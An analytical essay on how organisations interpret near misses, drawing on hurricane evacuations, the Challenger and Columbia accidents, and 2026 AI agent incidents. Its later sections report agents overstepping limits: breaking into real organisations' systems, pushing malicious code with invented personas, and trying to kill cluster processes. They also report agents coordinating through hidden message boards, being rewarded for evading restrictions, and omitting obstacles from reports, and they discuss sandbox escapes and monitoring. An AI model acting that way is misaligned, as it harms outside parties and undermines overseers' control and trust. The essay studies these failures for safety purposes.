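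Psychological safety could still increase reporting within a profession. A therapist who feels safe may report more than one who does not, even if therapists as a group feel less safe than physicians. But a hospital would learn very little about which profession has the most open culture by ranking them by number of reports.

### Leaving home for a storm that goes elsewhere

Dow and Cutter, as cited by Dillon, found that needless evacuations for Hurricane Bertha had little influence on people's decisions before Hurricane Fran. This is the main field result against the idea that coming through unharmed makes people careless.

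Those evacuations were needless only in hindsight. If Bertha had a real chance of striking South Carolina, it was a near miss for the state, and the warning was not false in Sandman's sense. But what people can learn from a storm depends on whether they evacuated. Someone who stays at home through a hurricane and suffers no damage has seen that she was safe without taking precautions. An evacuee who returns to an untouched street has lost a day and paid for a motel, which at most gives her a reason to doubt the forecasters.

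One miss gives a resident little reason to stay for the next storm. Suppose forecasters gave a 20% chance of a strike, and she thinks it equally likely that they were accurate or that the true chance was only 5%. The chance of a miss was 80% if they were accurate and 95% if they were exaggerating. After the storm misses, the probability that they exaggerated rises only from 50% to 54%, and her estimate of the chance of a strike from the next storm with the same forecast falls from 12.5% to 11.9%. If it was worth leaving for the first storm, it is very likely worth leaving for the second.

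Dow and Cutter therefore found roughly the behaviour we would expect from sensible people, which does not contradict the near-miss effect. Their result may also partly reflect who evacuated for Bertha. Those people were presumably more cautious than the people who stayed, so even if they had become a little less willing to leave, they could still have been more willing than their neighbours when Fran approached. A closer field test of the near-miss effect would follow people who stayed at home through a harmless hurricane and compare them with similar people whom no hurricane had reached.

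### More danger or better noticing

Tamuz's warning that voluntary reports do not reliably measure how often events occur applies here too. Suppose a hospital's reports rise from 20 to 30 a year. The hospital may have become more dangerous, with events rising from 40 to 60 and staff reporting half of them throughout. Or events may have stayed at 40 while the share that staff report rose from half to three quarters, leaving the hospital better informed about the same danger.

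This ambiguity can make studies appear to disagree. NASA's engineers reported more near misses when the safety climate was good, but Sherry's survey of transport workers found that those who saw a weak safety culture were more likely to report a near miss. The two studies probably used "report" differently. An engineer has to notice an anomaly and decide to file it before it enters NASA's database, while a worker answering a survey probably needs only to remember that something happened. A poor safety culture could easily lead to more near misses but fewer official reports.

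Accident figures can help tell the explanations apart, because accidents are harder to overlook than near misses. If near-miss reports rise by half and accidents stay level, better noticing becomes a more plausible explanation. But this comparison takes a long time where accidents are rare. If accidents rose from two a year to three, it would take nearly 20 years of records on each side of the change to have a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

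Automatic measurement does not depend on who files a report. Madsen and colleagues cite a month of data from equipment that tracks ground movements at four American airports. No two aircraft collided on a taxiway, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Aircraft interactions | Within three seconds | Per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy, New York | 148,883 | 8 | 5.4 |
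| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 64,607 | 6 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 16,433 | 5 | 30.4 |
| Hartsfield-Jackson, Atlanta | 253,360 | 21 | 8.3 |

Atlanta has the most close encounters but a lower rate than Minneapolis. Memphis has by far the highest rate, but that rate is based on only five events, and its 95% interval runs from about 10 to 71 per 100,000.

According to the Georgetown release, the researchers ask whether Atlanta's figures point to a greater risk of collision or to more skill at moving aircraft close together. In the two-probability model, the equipment gives a good estimate of q, the chance of a close encounter, but provides little information about r, the chance that one ends in a collision. Passing three seconds apart may be quite safe if the two crews can see each other, but it is a near miss if they can't. To tell these cases apart, somebody would have to find out what each crew saw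 in the 40 encounters.

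## What accident investigations show about earlier narrow escapes

Records of many small events contain little about how people argued over any one of them, but accident investigators can reconstruct those arguments from memos, meeting charts and testimony. Two of the most detailed reconstructions concern the space shuttles Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia, which broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. Seven astronauts died in each accident. In both cases, the fault behind the accident had appeared on earlier flights that landed safely.

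### Challenger

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were steel cylinders built from stacked segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first, and putty shielded them from the heat. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring in a field joint, one of the joints between segments. Nobody raised the damage at the top-level review before the next flight.

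By the end of 1982, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had concluded from tests that the joint bent as pressure rose, and that the backup ring might then lose contact. They reclassified the seal as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol still believed that the backup ring would work in all but exceptional cases.

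After two more primary rings eroded in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. Reviewers accepted further erosion because of that margin of about 5%.

NASA had meanwhile begun testing the seals with air at higher pressure, which could blow holes in the putty and let hot gas through. As the test pressure went up, the share of flights with O-ring damage or leakage in the booster's nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Engineers at both organisations knew about this side effect but accepted it because, at lower pressures, the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing.

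Two flights in 1985 were more alarming. The January flight was the coldest launch until then, with the joints at 53°F. Soot got past the primary rings in two field joints, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol told NASA that cold had made this leakage more likely and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". On the April flight, a primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed. Gas burned 0.171 inches into it, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and 0.032 inches into the backup ring, which held.

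The April flight escaped partly because the backup worked as its designers intended and partly because, by luck, the bad ring was not in a field joint. The same failure there would have been much more dangerous, because the backup in a field joint could lose contact. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote that July that it would be a "jump ball" whether such a joint held.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint, which was supposed to stay in place until someone resolved the problem or showed that it would not recur. He waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. He told the Commission that the constraint meant checking, before each flight, that the latest damage was within NASA's "experience base".

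On the evening before Challenger's launch, with forecasters expecting about 26°F, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. Its managers then reversed that advice, although their engineers still objected. The Presidential Commission found that the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the dispute.

The managers who discussed temperature that night compared only the flights with damaged rings. The temperatures on those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 250. This calculation leaves out one flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.

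Those figures cover damage to field joints only. If nozzle joints are included, 10 of the 19 warmer flights that engineers could inspect also had damaged rings, and the chance of the same coincidence is about 1 in 9. The flight history was therefore a clear warning only to someone with a reason to exclude the nozzle joints. Thiokol had such a reason, because it considered the field joint the greater risk. It also had results from a 1985 bench test, in which a ring at 75°F lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds and a ring at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes.

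### Columbia

Columbia's problem was the foam insulation on its external fuel tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) covers both general foam shedding and the rarer loss of large pieces from one place.

The tank shed debris almost routinely, although the original design rules forbade it. After the first flight in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-protection tiles. Photographs show foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions with available images. Shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles, and the Board concluded that foam had probably caused most of the debris hits.

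The piece that struck Columbia's wing came from the left bipod ramp, a thick, hand-shaped section of foam where the tank joined the orbiter. This ramp shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough images, or about 10%. Six of the seven came before Columbia's last flight. (BYU News gives at least seven earlier launches, but for foam strikes in general that is far too few, and for the ramp it is one too many.)

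| Launch | Foam missing from the ramp | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Repaired the tiles and closed the matter |
| January 1990 | The edge of a gap up to 28 inches wide | Made small vent holes in the foam nearby |
| June 1992 | About 26 by 10 inches | One office called it an accepted risk, another said it was not a safety issue |
| October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Did not notice until after the accident |
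| March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Did not notice until after the accident |
| October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Ordered a study, then let the deadline slip past the next two flights |

The Board concluded that "with each successful landing" engineers and managers appeared increasingly to regard foam loss as inevitable, and as either unlikely to endanger the shuttle or an acceptable risk. It inferred this largely from the language of NASA's reviews, in which NASA first described foam strikes as a serious threat, then as an "in-family" event (one within past experience), and then as a matter of maintenance between flights.

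The record of foam loss in general helped make losses from the ramp look harmless. At the review in October 2002, managers argued that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. But NASA then knew of only four losses from the ramp, and by the bound given earlier, four harmless losses are consistent with a chance of up to 53% that the next one is fatal.

NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would keep its foam on the next flight. The office used only the last 61 flights, which left out three known foam losses, and treated the two ramps alike even though no one had ever seen the right one shed foam. A 99% chance per flight implies a 2% chance of losing foam on at least one of the next two flights. The Board's rate implies about 18%, although that rate includes Columbia's last flight and two losses that NASA had missed.

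Safe landings influenced the decision to keep flying, and the Board thought that the schedule had probably played a part too. A long delay would have kept the space station's crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit and upset the schedule for launching a new section of the station.

### How a deviation becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying Challenger because she expected to find misconduct, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She found in NASA's documents that people had followed a clear procedure for making decisions. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct. She called the process behind it normalization of deviance, in which an organisation gradually accepts departures from its own standards that have so far done no harm.

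The process is a cycle that starts with an anomaly, such as gas burning a ring it was never supposed to reach. Engineers analyse the damage and estimate how much more the part could take. A review board formally accepts the risk, and the shuttle flies. The accepted damage then becomes the new baseline, so the next burned ring counts as familiar even though the original design allowed no burning.

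In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why each decision made sense to the people making it. After a flight with damage, the next flight often had less or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some problems came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them again, while others became so frequent that they seemed part of normal operation. Many parts had anomalies on every mission, so burned rings and lost foam stood out much less at the time than they do in hindsight.

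Two features of NASA kept the cycle going. Vaughan calls the first the "culture of production", meaning the pressure to keep to a schedule on which funding partly depended. NASA stopped flights for a clear threat, but it would not wait for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. She calls the second "structural secrecy", meaning that an organisation's layers can obscure a danger without anyone trying to hide it. In February 1985, for example, Thiokol's analysis of the cold flight ran to 18 pages, but by the top-level review it had shrunk to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

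Outcome bias is an error in one person's judgment, and normalization of deviance can happen without it. Suppose a review board accepts any erosion up to 10% deeper than the deepest it has already accepted. If the limit starts at 0.053 inches and each new case reaches it, the seventh acceptance raises the limit above 0.095 inches, the deepest erosion covered by the 1984 test. Every reviewer could truthfully say that the last case did no harm and that the new one is only slightly worse. The fault is in the rule, because it compares each case with the previous one instead of with the design.

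The Presidential Commission gave an explanation closer to the near-miss effect. It found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this to Russian roulette. It is hard to tell from the documents which account is right, because an engineer who writes "within the experience base" may be reporting a calculation or a feeling of safety. The answer affects the remedy, because describing an escape as a disaster that almost happened might help people who feel too safe, but a review board using the 10% rule would also need a fixed limit.

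Vaughan's picture of people following the rules needs some qualification, because individuals also made errors. Marshall's staff did not give the 1981 erosion a number in their tracking system, although other anomalies got one. They also failed to report the 1985 launch constraint to the next level of management, which NASA required. Five days before the last launch, someone wrongly marked the O-ring problem as closed. These errors look more like lapses than misconduct.

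Columbia is also weaker support for Vaughan's theory than it may appear. The Board drew the same parallels between the Challenger and Columbia accidents that she did, but she worked on its staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), largely wrote the chapter comparing them.

#### Thinner margins after success

In *Challenger*, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) describe a related process they call fine-tuning. Repeated success changes what decision-makers believe about their chances next time. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, keep adjusting the system as they learn from experience. These adjustments lower the chance of success and continue until something serious fails.

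In a hypothetical programme, the first flight has a 0.5% chance of disaster, and managers reduce the safety margins after each success, so the risk grows by a tenth each time. The programme has a 64% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, as the shuttle had before the Challenger disaster. The risk on the 25th flight would then be 4.9%, the highest so far, even though the programme's safety record would look better than ever.

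NASA did something like this when it cut its safety staff while flying more often. Fine-tuning describes the foam problem less well, because the ramp began losing foam early and NASA mostly tolerated the losses.

Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, argues in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (2019) that explanations like these start too late. He puts most of the blame on the shuttle's design, which placed a fragile craft beside its fuel tanks and gave the crew no means of escape. NASA had stopped calculating the risk of disaster during the Apollo programme because the numbers were bad publicity, and the success of the Moon landings then made such calculations seem too pessimistic.

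Later analysis put the shuttle's risk at about 1 in 100 per flight. At that rate, a programme of 135 flights has a 39% chance of at least two losses even if standards never slip, so the two disasters do not prove that the risk was growing. But Jones's argument does not explain why NASA left known faults in place for years, the question Vaughan set out to answer. Jones's story about Apollo is also an example of success making an organisation less careful.

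### Choosing cases by how they ended

In *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen write that the most common near misses are small failures in everyday business that cause no immediate harm. They also claim that near misses preceded every disaster they studied. In a later article, Tinsley says more cautiously that near misses come before "many, if not most" man-made disasters.

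Near misses preceded the losses of both Challenger and Columbia, but that shows little about how well near misses predict disasters. If nine programmes in ten had near misses, and these had nothing to do with which programmes later suffered a disaster, someone who studied five disasters would still have a 59% chance of finding near misses before all of them. Debris damaged the shuttle on every flight, so debris damage would have preceded the loss of Columbia even if a burst fuel line had caused it.

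An investigator working backwards from a disaster also has a good idea what to look for. After Columbia, the Board had NASA search its old images for missing ramp foam, and the search turned up two losses that nobody had noticed. Nobody makes such a search for the thousands of parts that never caused an accident. The night before Challenger's launch, managers made a similar mistake when they looked only at flights with damage and missed the pattern in the rest.

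A proper test would start with every anomaly that engineers logged over some period, whatever happened afterwards. People who did not know the outcomes would rate how serious each anomaly looked at the time and note whether the organisation had fixed or accepted it. Researchers could then compare how often accidents followed accepted and repaired faults with similar ratings. Without that matching, accepted faults might seem safer than repaired ones, because organisations tend to fix the faults that look worst. The airline study described earlier comes closer to this test than an accident report does, because it includes periods without accidents.

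The test would also have to include near misses that led to repairs, though these are rarely investigated. One example is the airline that changed its maintenance procedure after harmless slat failures. NASA had another in December 1988, when debris hit the shuttle Atlantis during launch. Inspectors later counted 707 dents and found one tile missing. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie behind the gap, and the shuttle's commander, Robert Gibson, told the Board that without it the heat of re-entry might have burned through.

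NASA traced the debris to a protective coating on the nose of a booster and switched to an improved material, though it may already have been planning the change. The Board listed later flights with serious debris damage but attributed none of that damage to the coating. The team that investigated the Atlantis damage had recommended that NASA look for ways to eliminate sources of debris in general, but the reform was narrow, and foam kept striking the shuttles. In 1988 mission control had the crew inspect Atlantis on the second day of the flight. Engineers also discovered the strike on Columbia on the second day of its flight, but managers declined to have the crew look for damage.

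## How AI incidents with little or no harm have been interpreted

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI developers or regulators take more risk after hearing of a near miss. In the closest study, *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI system that detects people for automatic trains. The danger of a missed person markedly affected the ratings in the first experiment. But the participants were not developers or regulators, and the researchers did not study what risks they would take next. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations make AI near misses easy to report and treat them as data about the health of the whole system. This advice comes from other high-reliability industries, and the paper does not test how people interpret near misses.

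The other evidence comes from public statements in which two companies and a government institute described a series of incidents in 2026 and what they did afterwards. Without a control group, these statements cannot show what the same organisations would have done if the incidents had not happened. Companies also write such statements with customers and legislators in mind, so the wording is weak evidence of what staff privately thought.

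### What limited the harm

All these incidents involved AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own by running commands and reading the results. Most happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which testers ask a model to break into a practice target to find out how dangerous its skills could be. Testers usually switch off the filters that block such requests in released products.

| Event | What the agents did | What limited the harm | Near miss? |
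|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's simulated replications | Attacked simulated targets | There was no real target | No |
| A command from an internal OpenAI model | Tried to end every process it could in one part of a computing cluster | The command timed out | Yes, with low stakes |
| OpenAI's research agents, May to early July | Communicated and reached the internet without permission | They had apparently not yet broken into another company | Probably |
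| UK AI Security Institute evaluation, July | Targeted real people and organisations | Outsiders recognised the malicious code | Partly |
| Anthropic's evaluations, from January | Got into the systems of real organisations | The agents kept to their assigned task, and one stopped | No, an intrusion |
| Hugging Face, July | Broke into a company's production servers | The company detected and stopped them | No, an intrusion |

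Of these incidents, the timed-out command reported by IT Brief New Zealand is the most like the oak on the lawn. As far as the account shows, nobody had set the time limit to catch destructive commands. But the likely loss was only some interrupted work, so the harm avoided was small.

After its incidents, Anthropic built a simulated practice scenario that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Its Claude Mythos 5 model was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models in roughly 30%. Luck played no part in the absence of harm, because the simulations never put outsiders in danger. These runs are more like crash tests than near misses, and they can provide more information about r, the chance that a dangerous situation ends badly, because testers can create the situation as often as they like.

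Some events can't be classified without facts that nobody has published. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months. By Sandman's reasoning about breaches of infection control, this was a near miss only if someone in those chats was trying to build a biological weapon.

An intrusion can still be a near miss for something worse. The organisations the agents broke into suffered a real breach, but the agents could presumably have done far more damage. ABS's broader definition would count such events as near misses. The hurricane and spacecraft experiments were about escapes without harm, so their findings apply less directly to these intrusions.

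### Malicious code that a stranger turned down

On 28 July, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems and stopped the evaluation within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

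AISI's investigation found that the incident caused no real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog post on the incident, quotes the technical report's qualification "to the best of our knowledge".

Whether this was a near miss depends on whose safeguards are counted. The software project reviews proposed changes partly to keep out bad code, so from its side a safeguard worked as intended. AISI had not set up that review and did not know who would do it, so from its side it was largely luck that a careful reviewer refused the code. The same reasoning applies to a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment built for such code. AISI says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

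The Crown Prosecution Service, the public prosecutor in England and Wales, apologised after an AI error in one lawyer's work and reviewed 78 of that lawyer's other cases. Apolitical points out that the review could show whether the lawyer had repeated the error, but not whether other staff were using the same workflow or whether a designed control would catch the next mistake.

AISI's figures also need careful interpretation. Two models took all the unsanctioned actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other nine runs with unsanctioned actions must therefore have been among the 43 with Mythos 5 (21%). But the runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Several runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible without going beyond its scope. The 21% is a poor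 guide to how Mythos 5 would behave on a different task, which AISI says it cannot yet estimate.

AISI's account supports both readings of a near miss. AISI stresses that no agent broke out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that separates the tests from its other systems, and Scientific American repeats the point. This supports a resilient reading, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had no need to break out. The remark about the narrow margin suggests a vulnerable reading, and AISI's response fits that one better. It began building tighter network controls and live monitoring, decided to require testers to justify internet access each time, and started auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

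According to the report, the access had been open because AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". As with the shuttle's hastily glued tiles, the lack of harm with earlier versions was weak evidence about the new ones. AISI does not say that this lack of harm was why it kept the old judgment, so this is at most a possible example of people growing comfortable with a risk.

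### Anthropic revises its account

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models got into the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 runs. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the agents took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems.

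Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model, and an alignment failure is one in which the model itself acts in ways its makers do not want. In the July post, Anthropic also noted that the most recent of the three models had stopped once it recognised that its target was real, and gave this as one reason for "cautious optimism" that the risk could be overcome. Although harm had occurred, Anthropic's interpretation is close to a resilient reading, because it attributes most of the fault to a setting that engineers can correct and treats the newest model's behaviour as a good sign.

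Fortune (2026) reported the next day that the models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment. Anthropic had said that no model deliberately tried to escape and that the path to the internet was open. Fortune's description was more alarming than Anthropic's and less accurate. Any attempt to make people see an event as a narrow escape risks similar inaccuracy.

The same facts can also support a harsher reading. Anthropic's post says the company found the three incidents through a "proactive review". A later letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives points out that the earliest had gone undetected for roughly three months and that the review began only after a competitor's disclosure. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's reply to Casar suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

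By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its description of the incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two alignment problems: the models seemed to interpret evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. A fuller assessment in September withdrew part of the July account. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on its written reasoning.

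The September assessment also undercut the main piece of good news, that the newest model had stopped its attack. When researchers restarted the model from points in the recorded run, it kept attacking in most of the new runs, so Anthropic concluded that the original stop "may have been a lucky outcome". In July the company had shown outcome bias by judging the model partly on how one run happened to end, although it had warned at the time that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

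Hurricane researchers have no way to run the same storm again from an hour before landfall. AI researchers can do something like it, and the gain in information can be large. Imagine a tester who starts with no idea how often a model stops, and so puts the chance at 50% with a Beta(1, 1) distribution. Seeing it stop once raises her estimate to 67%. If she then reruns the episode 20 times and the model stops in only 4, her estimate falls to 26%. (These numbers are invented; Anthropic says only that the model continued in most cases.)

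One weakness of reruns is that a model may behave differently in an artificial setting. In Anthropic's replications, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying those results to the real world.

The September assessment revealed a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but most of those runs presumably never came near a real organisation, so the figure mainly shows that such encounters were rare. The restarted runs are better evidence of what the newest model tends to do once it has reached a real organisation.

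### Early signs before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, while looking for answers to their test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Several earlier events were probably near misses, but the intrusion was not, because it seriously harmed another company.

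| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file | Apparently nothing |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The information did not reach those who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents moving through the network | On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop |
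| 4 to 8 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out a shared software service | Opened a security incident, repaired and rebuilt the service, and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Did not detect the wider activity until 19 July |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Connected the intrusion to its own tests on 20 July |

As with the shuttle's O-rings, engineers fixed the immediate fault and carried on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that rebuilding the service cleared the message board only as a side effect. The repair closed some of the agents' routes, but staff did not yet understand why agents meant to work alone had been using them together.

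The incident does not show that anyone felt reassured by an escape. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage were unaware of the message board and of how much the agents were communicating. If so, they could not have taken comfort from a near miss there. Vaughan's "structural secrecy" fits that part better, since one team had information that did not reach another. The decision on 27 June comes closer to the near-miss effect, because on-call staff saw a warning and let the evaluation run. They may have thought the agents were harmless, or they may have seen many similar alerts that came to nothing.

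Hindsight also makes these signs look clearer than they were. OpenAI writes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of them could have triggered an earlier response. To judge the staff fairly, an investigator would need to know how many alerts they received that month and how many looked as serious as this one. The outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, could not settle this. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked these two independent AI safety organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the account of May and June is OpenAI's own.

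Unlike a hurricane that misses a house, these early events could also raise q, the chance that the next run goes wrong, if they went unnoticed in training, even if nobody's attitude to risk changed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results, and OpenAI found that agents had sometimes received rewards after getting round their restrictions. The company says this can strengthen the behaviour. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that the intrusion was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

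OpenAI publicly expressed alarm from the start. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" and accepted stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity". In August the company called it a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. That phrase encourages people to think about the worse event that might come next, much as describing a near miss in terms of vulnerability does. It also extends the concern beyond one company's controls, and OpenAI adds that many other developers' models will soon have comparable abilities. A reader could conclude that everyone should slow down, or that one company's pause would achieve little.

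### Pauses and restarts

Both companies stopped some of their work. Nicole Kobie's report on a shelved model and the companies' own posts make clear that they slowed releases as well as research. The main interruptions to research were these:

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity evaluations | From 23 July | Internal and external tests had both resumed by 31 August, with new rules |
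| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Most had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | From July, with restarts case by case | Some resumed under new controls, while others needed more changes |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August |
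| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Training resumed without live internet access |

OpenAI refers to the "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its pause, which it presents as a safety commitment put into action. Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic as the second major laboratory to admit to such a pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* explains that OpenAI paused not only because of the intrusion but also because early evidence suggested that Astra, its next major model, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, a danger threshold in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra did reach that level. Part of the slowdown might therefore have happened without any incident.

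PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI, which slowed down in August, with Meta, which was speeding up. Yet by the end of that month, according to Axios, Meta had also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Evidently, having such an incident does not determine whether a company slows down.

OpenAI's autumn pause is the more interesting one for research on near misses because the incident that prompted it caused no reported harm. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI said it contained the incident, but it still suspended training of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying the agents escaped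 sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet.

OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and restarted training on 1 October, but with agents practising on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models "with no internet access", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that it did so because the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes a second concern, about how the model communicated "the type of work it's done" to users. The decision suggests that OpenAI did not treat harmless results as proof of safety.

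Nearly two months later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that the model came with stricter limits on cybersecurity requests, even though these somewhat hinder legitimate research. OpenAI had also built a central system called Control Room that monitors the models' internal tasks and can stop them.

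*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the new model's safety documentation, quotes OpenAI as finding the model similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That is uncomfortably close to the second reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, although the new model could have been worse than GPT-6 Astra and still better than GPT-6.1 Astra. The commentary argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is "losing ground", reasoning that the tests become more misleading and the challenge harder as models improve. That worry is reasonable, but the scores alone cannot establish it.

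By mid-November, the companies had resumed much of the work they had stopped, but they had kept or tightened many of the controls. The clearest relaxation involved the internal OpenAI model whose destructive command timed out. OpenAI had brought the model back into limited use and seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards for several weeks. Meanwhile, IT Brief New Zealand reports, the company had adjusted its deliberately cautious first controls so that they interrupted work less often. This could be a sensible response to unnecessary alarms if any checks that staff removed had never caught anything dangerous because they were badly aimed, or an early step towards complacency if there had been nothing dangerous to catch yet.

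### Rehberger's warning about quiet periods

Johann Rehberger made a general version of the complacency argument before any of these incidents became public. His 2025 essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* applied Vaughan's account of Challenger to companies that sell AI products. Willison (2025) quotes its central claims while discussing prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for an AI system to read and follow.

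Rehberger writes that language models are unreliable and do not always follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Companies nevertheless let their output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, and over time companies lower their guard or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". He concludes that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

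Rehberger is describing normalization of deviance rather than the near-miss effect, because a company that has seen no attacks knows of no narrow escape to misread. Either nobody attacked its product, or attacks failed without the company noticing. Researchers could test the claim by tracking how many human checks companies remove as their products go longer without a known attack, and by comparing products with similar abilities but different histories.

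The pauses count against a broad version of Rehberger's argument, in which AI companies ignore danger until a catastrophe. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up research time, and OpenAI also gave up a release. But most of these decisions came after agents had broken into real organisations, and Rehberger would expect a company to relax while nothing happens and stop after an intrusion. OpenAI's decisions to continue after the June alert and the July outage also fit his account, at least loosely.

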